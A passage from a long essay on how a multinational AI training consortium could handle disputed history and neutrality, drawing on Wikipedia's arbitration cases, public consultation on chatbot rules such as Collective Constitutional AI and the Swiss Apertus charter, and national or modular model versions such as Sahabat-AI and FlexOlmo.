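- It kept a special rule about sources. If somebody removes a source that is not a peer-reviewed article, an academic book or a publication by a reputable institution, nobody may put it back without agreement on the talk page or a noticeboard.
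- It asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, for guidance to researchers who write about editors.

Klein was dissatisfied because the ruling dealt with how people had behaved and left the falsified history alone. That description is accurate, since the committee did not order a review of any article. But the rule about sources changes content indirectly by making it harder to cite, for example, a nationalist website about events in a Polish village in 1942, even though the arbitrators could not rule on what happened there.

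The rule remains in place. The Foundation has since taken more interest in research on neutrality, and *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) advises scholars to examine the balance of viewpoints separately from tone. That distinction suits the Polish case, because an article can give the rescuers far too much space in calm language. It is unclear how much the disputed articles have improved. Bans on editors don't measure this, so someone would have to repeat Grabowski and Klein's reading to find out.

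For a consortium, the main lesson is that a persistent group can capture a process by using its procedures. The editors whom Grabowski and Klein criticised used Wikipedia's procedures for years, citing sources, quoting policies and taking part in discussions on the noticeboards, while most other people lacked the time or the Polish to check their sources.

### The article on genocide in Gaza

In December 2023 an editor created an English Wikipedia article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". By late 2025 its opening described the genocide as fact, in Wikipedia's own voice, and listed a UN commission of inquiry, human rights groups and many genocide scholars among those who had recognised it. Israel's government rejects the accusation.

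On 2 November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote on the talk page of the "Gaza genocide" article that it broke the neutrality policy and needed immediate correction, because the claim of genocide was "highly contested". He stressed that he was speaking for himself. According to NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025), he suggested a sentence saying that various governments, organisations and legal bodies had used or rejected the word genocide. An administrator had locked the article five days earlier because of editing disputes, though some newspapers reported that Wales had locked it.

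The fullest account of the exchange is an unfinished draft by The Signpost, which Wales called potentially misleading about his views. The first editor to answer him objected that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion and several requests for comment. Another asked why Wikipedia should give partisan governments and commentators the same weight as largely impartial UN experts and human rights scholars. Wales replied, "Because that's what neutrality demands." More than 40 outside groups asked Wikipedia to reject his intervention.

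Both sides cited the same policy, Wales for its instruction not to state seriously contested assertions as facts, and his opponents for its rule on due weight among reliable sources. The policy does not specify whether a government's denial is enough to make an assertion seriously contested. If it is, a state can stop Wikipedia from stating any atrocity as fact by denying it. If it isn't, editors can treat a legal question as settled while it is still before the International Court of Justice, as this one was when Wales wrote.

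Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, thinks the policy has changed for the worse. His draft of January 2002 forbade an article to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct", and he complains that editors now follow approved sources instead. His version would have helped Wales, and it is easier to apply to a dispute over an island, where both claims are lawful and neither involves denying a massacre. It works badly for the Holocaust, because an article that never implies that one side is right would have to treat Irving's position as one of the sides. The Signpost (2026) reported in July that the community had banned Sanger for canvassing, or calling in selected people to sway a discussion.

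In November 2026 the article still opened by stating the genocide as fact. An ordinary consensus of editors had held despite objections from Wikipedia's best-known figure. In a project with a lead institution, someone of his standing would probably have got the sentence changed the same day.

Pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian groups have both tried to influence Wikipedia's coverage of this topic. In 2008, leaked emails appeared to show CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog, advising supporters to edit unrelated articles until they became administrators. In 2024, the news site Jewish Insider reported that volunteers from the coalition Tech for Palestine had coordinated their work on a chat server, and estimated that they had made 260 edits to 114 articles. In January 2025, Wikipedia's arbitrators banned eight editors from the topic, six of them broadly pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israeli, for their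 conduct and not their opinions. They also created a restriction meant to hold back people who edit about nothing else. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) explains that it limits an editor to making a third of their edits in the topic in any 30 days.

Neither camp is satisfied. ADL's *Damage Done*, from October 2026, complains that banned editors' work stays in the articles without review. A month later, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) describes two decades of outside pressure on Wikipedia, including a campaign by the ADL. Both are advocacy reports by organisations with a stake in the result. The ADL's complaint does, however, follow from the way arbitration works, because a ban removes an editor but leaves their text for other editors to check if they have time.

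### Whose sources count as reliable

Even if everybody applied the rules honestly, critics could object that reliable sources are spread very unequally across countries and languages. University presses, peer-reviewed journals and newspapers with fact-checkers need money and a fairly free press. If B had spent 40 years under a censor, its best evidence about the island might be fishermen's memories and illegal pamphlets, and Wikipedia's rules would allow hardly any of that. Due weight would then give A more space because A had more publishers. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) summarises research that starts from the same concern, that online content overwhelmingly represents knowledge produced in English. The special rule for Polish wartime history originally favoured English sources over Polish ones of equal quality.

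Defenders can answer that the policy judges a source by its reputation for accuracy, whatever its language. Bias alone doesn't disqualify a source, so an editor may cite B's most partisan newspaper for what people in B believe, as long as the article says whose view it is. Weighting views by population instead would favour the bigger country, and giving every government equal space would reward the one with the most extreme position.

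This is a good reply where B has published sources that editors have overlooked, but it doesn't help much where nobody has published anything. A consortium has an advantage here because it is free to record the fishermen, scan the pamphlets and pay historians from both countries to write about them before training starts.

The rules also depend on having enough editors with different opinions. Alaexis, an editor of Israeli–Palestinian articles, told The Signpost (2024) that the results are often quite good when editors have different biases but follow the other policies. Research broadly supports this. Articles edited by many people with opposing views tend to be at least as neutral as comparable sources, while those with few or like-minded editors tend to reflect those editors' bias.

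Many of Wikipedia's 342 language versions have few editors, and like-minded administrators can take one over, as happened in Croatian. The Signpost (2025) reported that experienced volunteers said neutrality is hard to enforce where a language's policies are unclear or underdeveloped. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presented a working group's proposal for a few short sentences that every version could translate and link to. Under the proposal, no consensus of editors could override neutrality. The editor ToBeFree replied that consensus often ends up as a vote, that different Wikipedias will vote differently, and that a global text can't fix this. The Wikimedia Foundation's involvement has also caused unease because it had long left editorial decisions to volunteers, as *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) notes.

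ToBeFree's point applies even more to consortia. If only one member reads B's language, a rule about B's sources amounts to that member's judgement, however carefully the others worded it.

### From an article to a corpus

Wikipedia's rules were written for articles, where a disputed claim appears with its source, as in "according to B's government." A training corpus, however, contains thousands of documents that assert one claim or the other without attribution, and training on them adjusts the same weights. The model may learn that both claims exist without reliably learning who makes them.

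Due weight also applies to one subject at a time, whereas sampling weights apply to whole archives. Suppose one token in 10,000 in A's archive concerns the island, but one in 1,000 in B's, because B lost the island and writes about it constantly. If A supplies 8 billion tokens and B 2 billion, the training data contains about 0.8 million tokens on the island from A and 2 million from B. B provides 20% of the text but 71% of the text about the island. If the consortium raises B's share to 40% to improve the model's grasp of B's language, B's share of the island text rises to 87%. A's delegates would have reason to complain, even though nobody intended to change how the model treats the island's history.

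To apply due weight properly, engineers would have to find all the passages on the island, sort them by viewpoint and sample each viewpoint in proportion to its prominence in the academic histories. They could do this for one island, but hardly for every war and ruler in the corpus.

Wikipedia is also much easier to correct than a model. If a historian finds a treaty that weakens A's claim, an editor can change the article tomorrow, and everyone who opens it will see the new version. A model keeps what it has learned until its developers train it further, and people who have downloaded the old weights can go on using them.

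The rules fit better at a later stage. A behaviour rule could require the model to report each significant claim, name who makes it and avoid sounding more certain than the histories do. Developers would then reward answers that follow the rule. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) trains a model in roughly this way to give neutral answers on controversial topics. It takes its topics from outside lists and assumes that a significant part of the population supports the views it presents. Wikipedia's policy differs because it follows reliable sources and disregards public opinion. In a dispute between a country of 100 million and one of five million, this difference could decide how much space each country's claim gets.

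A consortium could also keep a small collection of checked texts on disputed subjects and have the model consult it before answering. This approach is the closest to Wikipedia's, because members could argue about the texts in public and correct them overnight. The same paper describes an earlier system by Chen and colleagues that looked up different perspectives before writing an answer. It typically failed by inventing material or not covering the perspectives properly, so someone would still have to check the answers against the texts.

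### How well models apply the rules

All of this assumes that a model can follow a neutrality rule. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2024) tested this on real Wikipedia edits. Half were versions that editors had flagged as biased, and half were the editors' corrections. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium had to classify each as biased or neutral. The best prompt reached 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding Wikipedia's policy or ten examples to the prompt made no significant difference. Whatever the prompt, GPT-3.5 labeled too many edits as biased and Mistral-Medium too few.

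The models relied heavily on loaded words. They wrongly flagged a sentence that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A model that does this might also flag an accurate report of what B's president had called A's navy.

GPT-4 did better at rewriting biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors removed, but these made up only 37% of the words it took out. It changed about 14 words per edit and mostly added words, while the editors changed fewer than four and mostly deleted them. When 147 Americans compared the versions without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. A consortium that relied on ordinary users to judge neutrality might therefore favor wording that Wikipedia's experienced editors would cut.

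These models are very old, as Bayer and Bri also note, and current ones would probably score higher. The experiment also tested only wording, so a model could pass it while giving A's claim ten times too much space.

More recent work suggests that AI models still rate neutrality differently, even when they use the same written definition. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four models rated the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, its AI-written rival. All four gave the same score to only 34% of the Wikipedia articles and 14% of the Grokipedia articles, although their scores for 91% of the Wikipedia articles were within one point of each other. If a consortium uses a model to check answers for neutrality, the choice of model will affect which answers pass.

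Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that AI text often breaks the site's rules on neutrality, verifiability and original research, and one noticed that it tends to be too positive. The editors check and rewrite it heavily before using it. English Wikipedia has since banned AI text that no person has reviewed.

Due weight also requires a model to judge sources against each other, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a weakness in how models do this. It gave models several conflicting sources and measured how far each one moved the answer. Adding statistics to a claim could increase its influence, and in marketing and public health, impossible statistics worked as well as valid ones, or nearly as well. Models discounted them somewhat more in questions about venture capital. The study did not cover territorial disputes, but a survey from A's ministry might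 sway a model even if it reported that 104% of the islanders feel loyal to A.

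## The public is asked: surveys and deliberation on behaviour rules

Wikipedia's neutrality policy disregards what most people think. A rival view starts from public opinion, because neither engineers nor ministries represent the people a model will affect. Engineers answer to their employers, and a government may gain from prolonging a dispute that its citizens would happily drop. When country A's ministry insists that the model describe the island as A's, nobody has checked whether A's citizens want that. Many of them may prefer a model that presents both claims.

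Behaviour rules also deal largely with how to treat people, such as whether to volunteer an opinion or when to decline a question, and a computer science degree gives no one special authority on that. Supporters of public consultation therefore want developers to ask the public directly. BigScience ran a questionnaire on its charter, but only its own collaborators could answer it.

### From statements to rules

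In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked 1,002 adults in the United States to propose rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

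Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on rules Anthropic already used. Everyone had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, insults and requests that training could not meet, such as having the model report crimes.

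The organisers ranked the remaining statements by their support across opinion groups, and kept the highest-ranked until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The training method, constitutional AI, uses the list of rules twice. The model first learns from answers revised to fit the rules, and then an AI judge applies the rules to choose between new answers.

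Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas, but the public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined more often when asked about political opinions.

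These differences fit the rules, but the experiment did not measure whether a model follows a particular rule. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that this was still untested. For the island, testing this matters more than the ballot, since B gains little from a rule the model does not follow.

### Group-aware consensus

Adding up all the votes would let a large country outvote a small one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the American experiment amounted to a kind of majority rule. Its ranking was meant to prevent that, by using group-aware consensus, a measure built into Polis. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula:

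score of a statement = (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2) in each group, multiplied across all groups

The added 1 and 2 give a group that has not voted a value of one half, and they pull the value for a group with very few votes toward one half. Because the groups' values are multiplied together, strong opposition from one group can give a statement a low score, however popular it is with the others.

Suppose 1,000 people in country A and 100 in country B vote on two statements about how a model should describe an island both countries claim. Under statement 1, the model would say that the island belongs to A but that B disagrees. Under statement 2, it would report both claims without choosing between them.

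| | Agree in A | Agree in B | All votes pooled | Score, grouped by country | Score, two mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 900 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 | 84% | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Statement 2 | 700 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | 70% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Statement 1 has more support when votes are pooled. When votes are grouped by country, statement 2 wins with a score of 701/1,002 × 71/102, or about 0.49, compared with 901/1,002 × 21/102, or about 0.19, for statement 1.

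The last column shows how much the result depends on the grouping. Polis places voters on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, not where they live, and uses an algorithm to find clusters. If most statements on the ballot are about politeness or jokes, people may cluster by their taste in chatbots instead of by country. If two clusters each contain half of A's voters and half of B's, and support is the same in both, statement 1 wins after all, and B loses because the ballot had too few statements about the island.

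In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise this reliance on a single division into groups. They also show that the product gives odd results when groups differ in size. If one group has 70 voters and the other has 30, and 60 people favour a statement, support of 60% in both groups scores 0.36. Support from 30 people in each group, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one, scores 0.43. A rule that most of A's voters don't support could therefore score higher than one that majorities in both countries accept.

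Remesh, another platform, usually starts with fixed groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. That would suit a consortium better, because the rule is easy to explain, nobody can change the groups by adding questions about jokes, and statement 2 still wins, by 70% to 20%. But fixed national groups hide divisions within a country, such as the one between the islanders and everybody else in B. Blair and colleagues propose averaging a statement's score over the divisions created by all the other statements. This accounts for many more disagreements, but the national division then counts only in proportion to its share of the statements on the ballot.

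A consortium also needs a cut-off. The American experiment's limit of 95 ideas produced a cut-off score of 0.723. Two groups can reach that score with about 85% support in each, or with 95% in one and 77% in the other. Statement 2 would fall below this cut-off, so the model would have no rule about the island.

### Asking people in several countries

The American experiment could not show how people in different countries would judge the same answer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers and encouraged them to discuss values and controversies with language models. The participants came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to train personalised models. Each described in a few sentences how an AI should behave, then talked to up to four models and rated their answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".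 Preferences varied substantially, especially between countries and cultures.

PRISM's British and American samples, of 300 people each, match the census. That leaves at most 900 people for the other 73 countries, or about 12 per country. Twelve English speakers can show that people in their country disagree with people in another, but they can't represent their country in a vote.

Community Alignment, a project led by Meta, has much larger national samples. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, most of them in their own languages. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The answers differed, for example, in whether they appealed to religious tradition or to secular reasoning. People disagreed widely within every country, and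 the English answers of 21 leading models covered only 41% of people's preferences.

People in such research usually choose between answers written by the same models. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four ordinary answers included one with a traditional outlook only 15% of the time. When they told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They then used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries. A consortium that offered four polite variations of "the island is disputed" would learn which wording people like, but not whether they want the model to mention that B's villagers were driven out.

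Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, adds discussion to surveys. According to the project's *Democracy and AI*, the program held six rounds in 2025 with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. It selects people from different parts of each population, uses AI to translate and guide the discussion, and looks for minority concerns and views shared across divisions. The idea is that people judge better after hearing the other side and facing trade-offs. The main product is a map of public priorities for labs and governments, which are not required to follow it.

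Companies have also consulted the public on their own rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's written behaviour rules with the views of over 1,000 people worldwide. The rules and the public's views largely agreed, and OpenAI changed some rules where they differed. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but OpenAI did not show these to other participants. On Polis, by contrast, people in A can vote for a suggestion from a fisherman in B.

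### The Swiss charter

Apertus, the Swiss model, comes from a single country, but that country has four national languages and a long habit of compromise among their speakers. Its charter is a rare case of written behaviour rules that a public project both tested on residents and used in training. After drafting the charter's 11 articles, the developers asked 163 Swiss residents how far a chatbot should follow each one, and counted only the answers of the 88% who passed an attention check.

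About 91% of the answers were "usually" or "always" and 3% were negative. Leaving out the neutral answers gives the agreement rate of about 97% that *Apertus* reports. The residents could approve or reject an article, but the survey did not ask them to rewrite it. In a second task, they ranked the articles by importance. Evidence and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin. Collective decision-making and resolving value conflicts, the two that a consortium with a border dispute would need most, were among the lowest.

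The charter requires the model to separate facts from speculation, admit when the evidence is insufficient, and avoid "taking sides too soon". To apply it to controversial topics, the developers gave the full text to Alibaba's Qwen and had it score possible answers from 1 to 9. This meant that a Chinese company's model graded how well the answers fitted Swiss neutrality, which would matter a good deal for a question about Taiwan. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) describes various open-weight models doing this judging, which should reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

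Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, also says that the charter reflects "our current view" and that the model's behaviour is trained without direct human feedback. The first charter promised broader public participation in later revisions. In September 2026, Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* reported that the team would receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, Proton's AI assistant. This feedback could reveal bad answers, but users who choose to comment aren't a representative sample of the Swiss public, and commenting doesn't give them a vote on the charter.

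### Who writes the ballot

Critics can object that these procedures move power from the people who write the rules to the people who write the questions. In the American experiment, the organisers chose the examples, the moderation policy, the cut-off and the final wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these choices but think the 21 examples made little difference among 275 statements. They published the data so that others could try different choices. Publishing it is a fair defence against suspicion of rigging, but only people with the skills and time to repeat the analysis can use it.

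Errors in recruitment are harder to correct afterwards. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some funded teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI than other people, and that most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. If B's islanders have no broadband, a sample balanced by age and gender may contain none of them.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, accept that nobody can vote on the first voting procedure before it exists. They want its designers to state who they are, what mandate they have and whether the public's decision is binding. Their proposal, which uses Denmark as its example, combines public input with a committee that deliberates on each rule. In their simulations the rules stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the committee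 acted in good faith. This is encouraging as a defence against capture, but it assumes a committee that mostly acts in good faith, which a divided consortium would struggle to appoint. A's delegates could also act in good faith and still believe A's national narrative.

### Does agreement only reward vague rules?

Nearly everyone can support a rule to be neutral, but A's voters may think a neutral answer starts with the treaty, and B's that it starts with the expulsion. Huang and colleagues concede that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The Swiss charter may have received 97% support partly because few people would vote against clear answers or respectful communication.

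Vague rules can still be useful, as the different replies about the moon landing suggest. *C3AI* reviews research which found that a few general principles can make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones help to give finer control over its behaviour. The Computational Democracy Project replies that statements on Polis tend to become more specific over days or weeks, and that organisers usually pass the results, including the divisive ones, to a further discussion. A consortium would have to leave time for both before post-training.

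The island's ballot could also force people to choose, by showing two complete answers and asking which one the model should give. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked 1,789 American adults to decide between pairs of values, such as safety and honesty, in concrete scenarios. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders. People made the same choice both times in about 79% of cases. They took longer over pairs where they switched, which the study interprets as a sign of indifference rather than carelessness.

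Some disagreements will remain even when the question is precise. Beltoft and colleagues would mark such a rule as "contested" and print the minority's version beside the main one, with equal standing and a note of who supports it. The same people should draft both versions so that the minority's isn't written less well. The record will show if one group is in the minority at every revision. The proposal doesn't settle what the model should say when a rule is contested. The model could present the range of views, use the main version by default or refer the user to a person.

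### Voting on history

A majority vote can't establish whether a treaty is genuine, and neither can group-aware consensus. If voters in both A and B believe that the islanders left voluntarily, a rule telling the model to say so will score very well. The few hundred islanders who remember soldiers at the door will barely affect either country's result.

Defenders can reply that the public should decide how the model handles disputes and leave the facts to evidence. The public seems to want this too, given the American participants' stress on objectivity and the Swiss ranking. Beltoft and colleagues make the same distinction in their procedure. It allows a rule to be contested only if the disagreement is about values rather than questions evidence could settle, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and persists after informed discussion.

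This works well for the date of a treaty, but the island dispute mixes questions of fact and value. Archives may show whether A's navy threatened B before the signing, but whether a treaty signed under threat should still count after a century is partly a question of values. Each side will try to classify its strongest point as a fact and its weakest as a value. The public can still help if asked the right question. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 101 participants which AI rules they personally preferred and which they preferred for the whole American population. A voter in A may be certain that the island is A's and still accept that a model shared with B should report both claims.

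### The island on the ballot

C's institute organises the vote for A, B and C. It fixes the groups by country, invites 1,000 people from A and 100 from B, and gives them two weeks to discuss through a translation program. Statement 2 wins with 70% support on each side. B's delegates are delighted, because A's ministry had predicted that A's citizens would never accept such a rule.

The post-training team, which now has to write the examples, asks whether the model should name A first because A governs the island, or B first because alphabetical order usually favours A and someone has suggested taking turns. This question was not put to voters. They were asked about a proposal to mention the expulsion, which 80% of B's voters supported but only 30% of A's, so it failed. The institute prints the proposal in the charter as a minority text. A's ministry asks for its removal, pointing out that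 the invitation to voters described the exercise as a consultation.

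## Each country keeps its own version

A's ministry would have had less to complain about if A and B had each received their own model. Most of what a language model learns, such as grammar, arithmetic and how to summarise a letter, is useful in every country, and it is also the expensive part to train. On this view, consortium members should pay for that part together and leave disputed matters to each country. The shared training run can then start on time, without anyone having to win the argument about the island.

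Supporters also doubt that outsiders should settle such matters. Indonesians may want other Indonesians, not a team in Singapore, to decide how a model describes Suharto. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* reports that delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration on AI sovereignty in Bangkok in February 2026. The declaration states that countries must own the development of models for the models to reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values". States that agree might join a consortium only if they can keep their own version of the model.

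### Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian version of SEA-LION

The simplest method is for each country to train the shared model further on its own text. In Indonesia, the telecom company Indosat and the technology company GoTo launched Sahabat-AI in November 2024 with support from AI Singapore and the Indian firm Tech Mahindra, according to Reuters' *Indonesia's Indosat, GoTo launch local-language AI model* (2024).

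One of the first Sahabat-AI models was trained in three stages. Google trained the original model, Gemma 2. AI Singapore trained that on about 200 billion more tokens to make SEA-LION v3, according to AI Singapore's *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3*. GoTo's model card, *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1*, reports that GoTo and AI Singapore then trained SEA-LION v3 on roughly 50 billion more. That last stage took 32 processors seven days, or about 5,400 processor-hours, which even a small ministry could afford to rent.

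It is less clear how much of the result is a national choice. Just over half of the added text came from SEA-LION's existing Indonesian collection, and about 39% was English text and code. Javanese and Sundanese made up 3% each. A separate 2% came from Indonesian-language wikis and news. The news came from Voice of America (the US government's broadcaster) and Global Voices (an international citizen media project). The card lists 38 developers, 28 of them under AI Singapore.

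On the card, Sahabat-AI scored higher than SEA-LION v3 in Javanese (69.9 to 63.4) and Sundanese (62.4 to 56.9), but lower in Indonesian (60.0 to 62.4). The tests cover skills such as translation and summarising, not history, so they can't show whether Sahabat-AI describes Suharto any differently.

The project has since grown. Fortune (2025) reported a 70-billion-parameter model with a public chat service, and The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026) reported another from GoTo, a 27-billion-parameter model for Indonesian and four regional languages.

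*Komdigi and Indosat introduce 'Sahabat-AI' to strengthen Indonesia's digital sovereignty* (Carmona, 2026) describes an app that Indonesia's communications ministry launched with Indosat, with safeguards aligned with Indonesian social norms and cultural values. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called for AI built with "our national interests".

The same ministry demanded that the history outlet neohistoria Indonesia take down a post about the mass rapes of 1998, Global Press Journal reports. Rioters attacked the victims, many of them ethnic Chinese women, in the days before Suharto fell. The demand concerned a post, not the app's answers, but it suggests that people who remember something inconvenient could lose when a country gets its own version. Disputes between countries then move inside each country, where the government is usually much stronger than those people.

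Members that make national versions still have to agree on the shared base, including its corpus, filters and licence, because every version inherits them. They also depend on whoever updates the base. In late 2025 AI Singapore moved to Gemma 3 for SEA-LION v4, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. A country that built its version on the old base then has to repeat its training or fall behind.

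Malaysia avoided this dependence because the conglomerate YTL built the country's ILMU model from scratch with Universiti Malaya. This took far more resources, as Fulcrum notes, but a country that has them has little need of a consortium.

### FlexOlmo: modules a member can withdraw

A second method keeps one model but makes each member's part removable. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for owners such as hospitals and banks that cannot hand over their text. It works in four steps:

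1. One team trains a public model on text that everybody may use.
2. Each owner copies this model and adds a module, a block of weights that begins as a copy of part of the public model. The owner freezes everything else and trains only the module, on its own text and its own computers.
3. The owner hands over the module and a list of numbers that roughly summarises its text. Together, these lists form the router, which scores how well each module suits a given token.
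4. The finished model runs the modules with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

output = sum over the top *k* modules of (weight from the router × output of the module)

The owners train their modules separately, but the modules can still work together because each is trained alongside the same frozen public model. When the team left the public model out of this training in a test with four modules, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, before any tuning of the router.

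The full model had eight modules, counting the public one, and used four at a time. It averaged 52.4 on a range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In the smaller test, a tuned FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the text together, with about twice the computing, averaged 51.5, nearly four points higher. With equal computing, the joint model averaged only 46.3.

For B, the main attraction is the right to leave. Partners of a lead institution lose their leverage once they deliver their text, but here B's archive stays on B's computers. Removing B's module also removes everything the model learned from the archive. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and did about as well as before on other tasks. But B could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

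The model can also leak some of its training text. Shi and colleagues tried to make it reproduce 10,000 documents used to train its mathematics module and succeeded with 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never seen them. A library that sells access to its archive might accept that risk, but one holding secret witness statements probably shouldn't. For sensitive text, they recommend training methods that give formal privacy guarantees.

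FlexOlmo's modules covered subjects such as mathematics, code and news, which rarely contradict each other. No one knows how the model would behave if A's and B's modules were both active in the same sentence about the island. The lists in the router start as averages over many documents, and the island fills only a small part of either archive. The router would therefore probably respond more to a question's language than to its subject, and send a question in B's language to B's module.

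A question in English would be harder to place. FlexOlmo uses a member's module in preference to the public one only if

score of the member's module + *b* > score of the public module

where *b* is a negative number. The closer *b* is to zero, the more often the model uses that member's module. A and B could have the same quarrel over *b* that they had over the sampling exponent.

They would also have to agree on the public model, which doesn't change when a country withdraws. If it learned from a million web pages that place the island in A, their influence remains after B leaves.

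Later work extends the method. *FlexMoRE* (2026) allows smaller modules of different sizes, which would help a member with few processors. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies separately trained modules to post-training, so B might eventually keep its behaviour rules, as well as its archive, in a module.

### One model that gives several accounts

The third method needs no separate training. A single model sets out several accounts side by side, as a few school history books do, or adapts its account to the user. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

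| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Its answer about the island | What members must agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers | Reports the claims of both A and B | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Reflects a perspective it is told to take | Argues for A when set to A's perspective | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Names A in some chats and B in others | Whose opinions to count |

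The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The two tests can give different results. If most people in A believe that the islanders left voluntarily, the belief passes the second test even if nothing in the archives supports it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

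One system of this kind, Modular Pluralism, combines a base model with models trained for particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a further model then merges their answers into one. The paper's own method instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives directly. With Modular Pluralism, A and B could each train a community model without consulting the other. But they would still have to choose the merging model, which determines which claim comes first and how many words each one gets.

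Steerable pluralism is the closest to separate national versions, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts both cultural alignment and personalisation as forms of it. It risks treating everyone in a group as if they held the same views. A user in B who doubts B's claim would still get the national narrative, because the model has been told to answer like someone from B.

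Models already shift in this way without being told to. In July 2026, PBS described research in which ChatGPT answered differently in English and in Chinese when asked whether China is a democracy. The researchers warned that American models can absorb a government's influence from text in the language it controls. A consortium that wants a steerable model should therefore decide whether to let answers vary with the language of the question, because otherwise the training data will determine whether they do.

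Distributional pluralism suits a model that simulates an opinion poll, but it is a poor way to answer a question about a border. If A has ten times B's population and everyone backs their own country, the model gives A's answer in ten chats out of eleven. If the consortium weights the countries equally, the model gives A's answer in half of them. Either way, each user sees one side and may never learn that there is another.

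### Four Wikipedias in closely related languages

Sahabat-AI is too recent to show what separate versions do to a dispute over many years. Wikipedia offers a longer record. Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Montenegrin are so similar that their speakers can read one another's texts with little trouble. Wikipedia opened a joint Serbo-Croatian edition in January 2002, and editors then created separate Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian ones. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, give these figures:

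| Edition | Opened | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices reading it per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbo-Croatian | January 2002 | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | December 2002 | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Croatian | February 2003 | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbian | February 2003 | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |

All four editions share the same core principles, including neutrality, but each edition's editors write and enforce most of its rules. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation.

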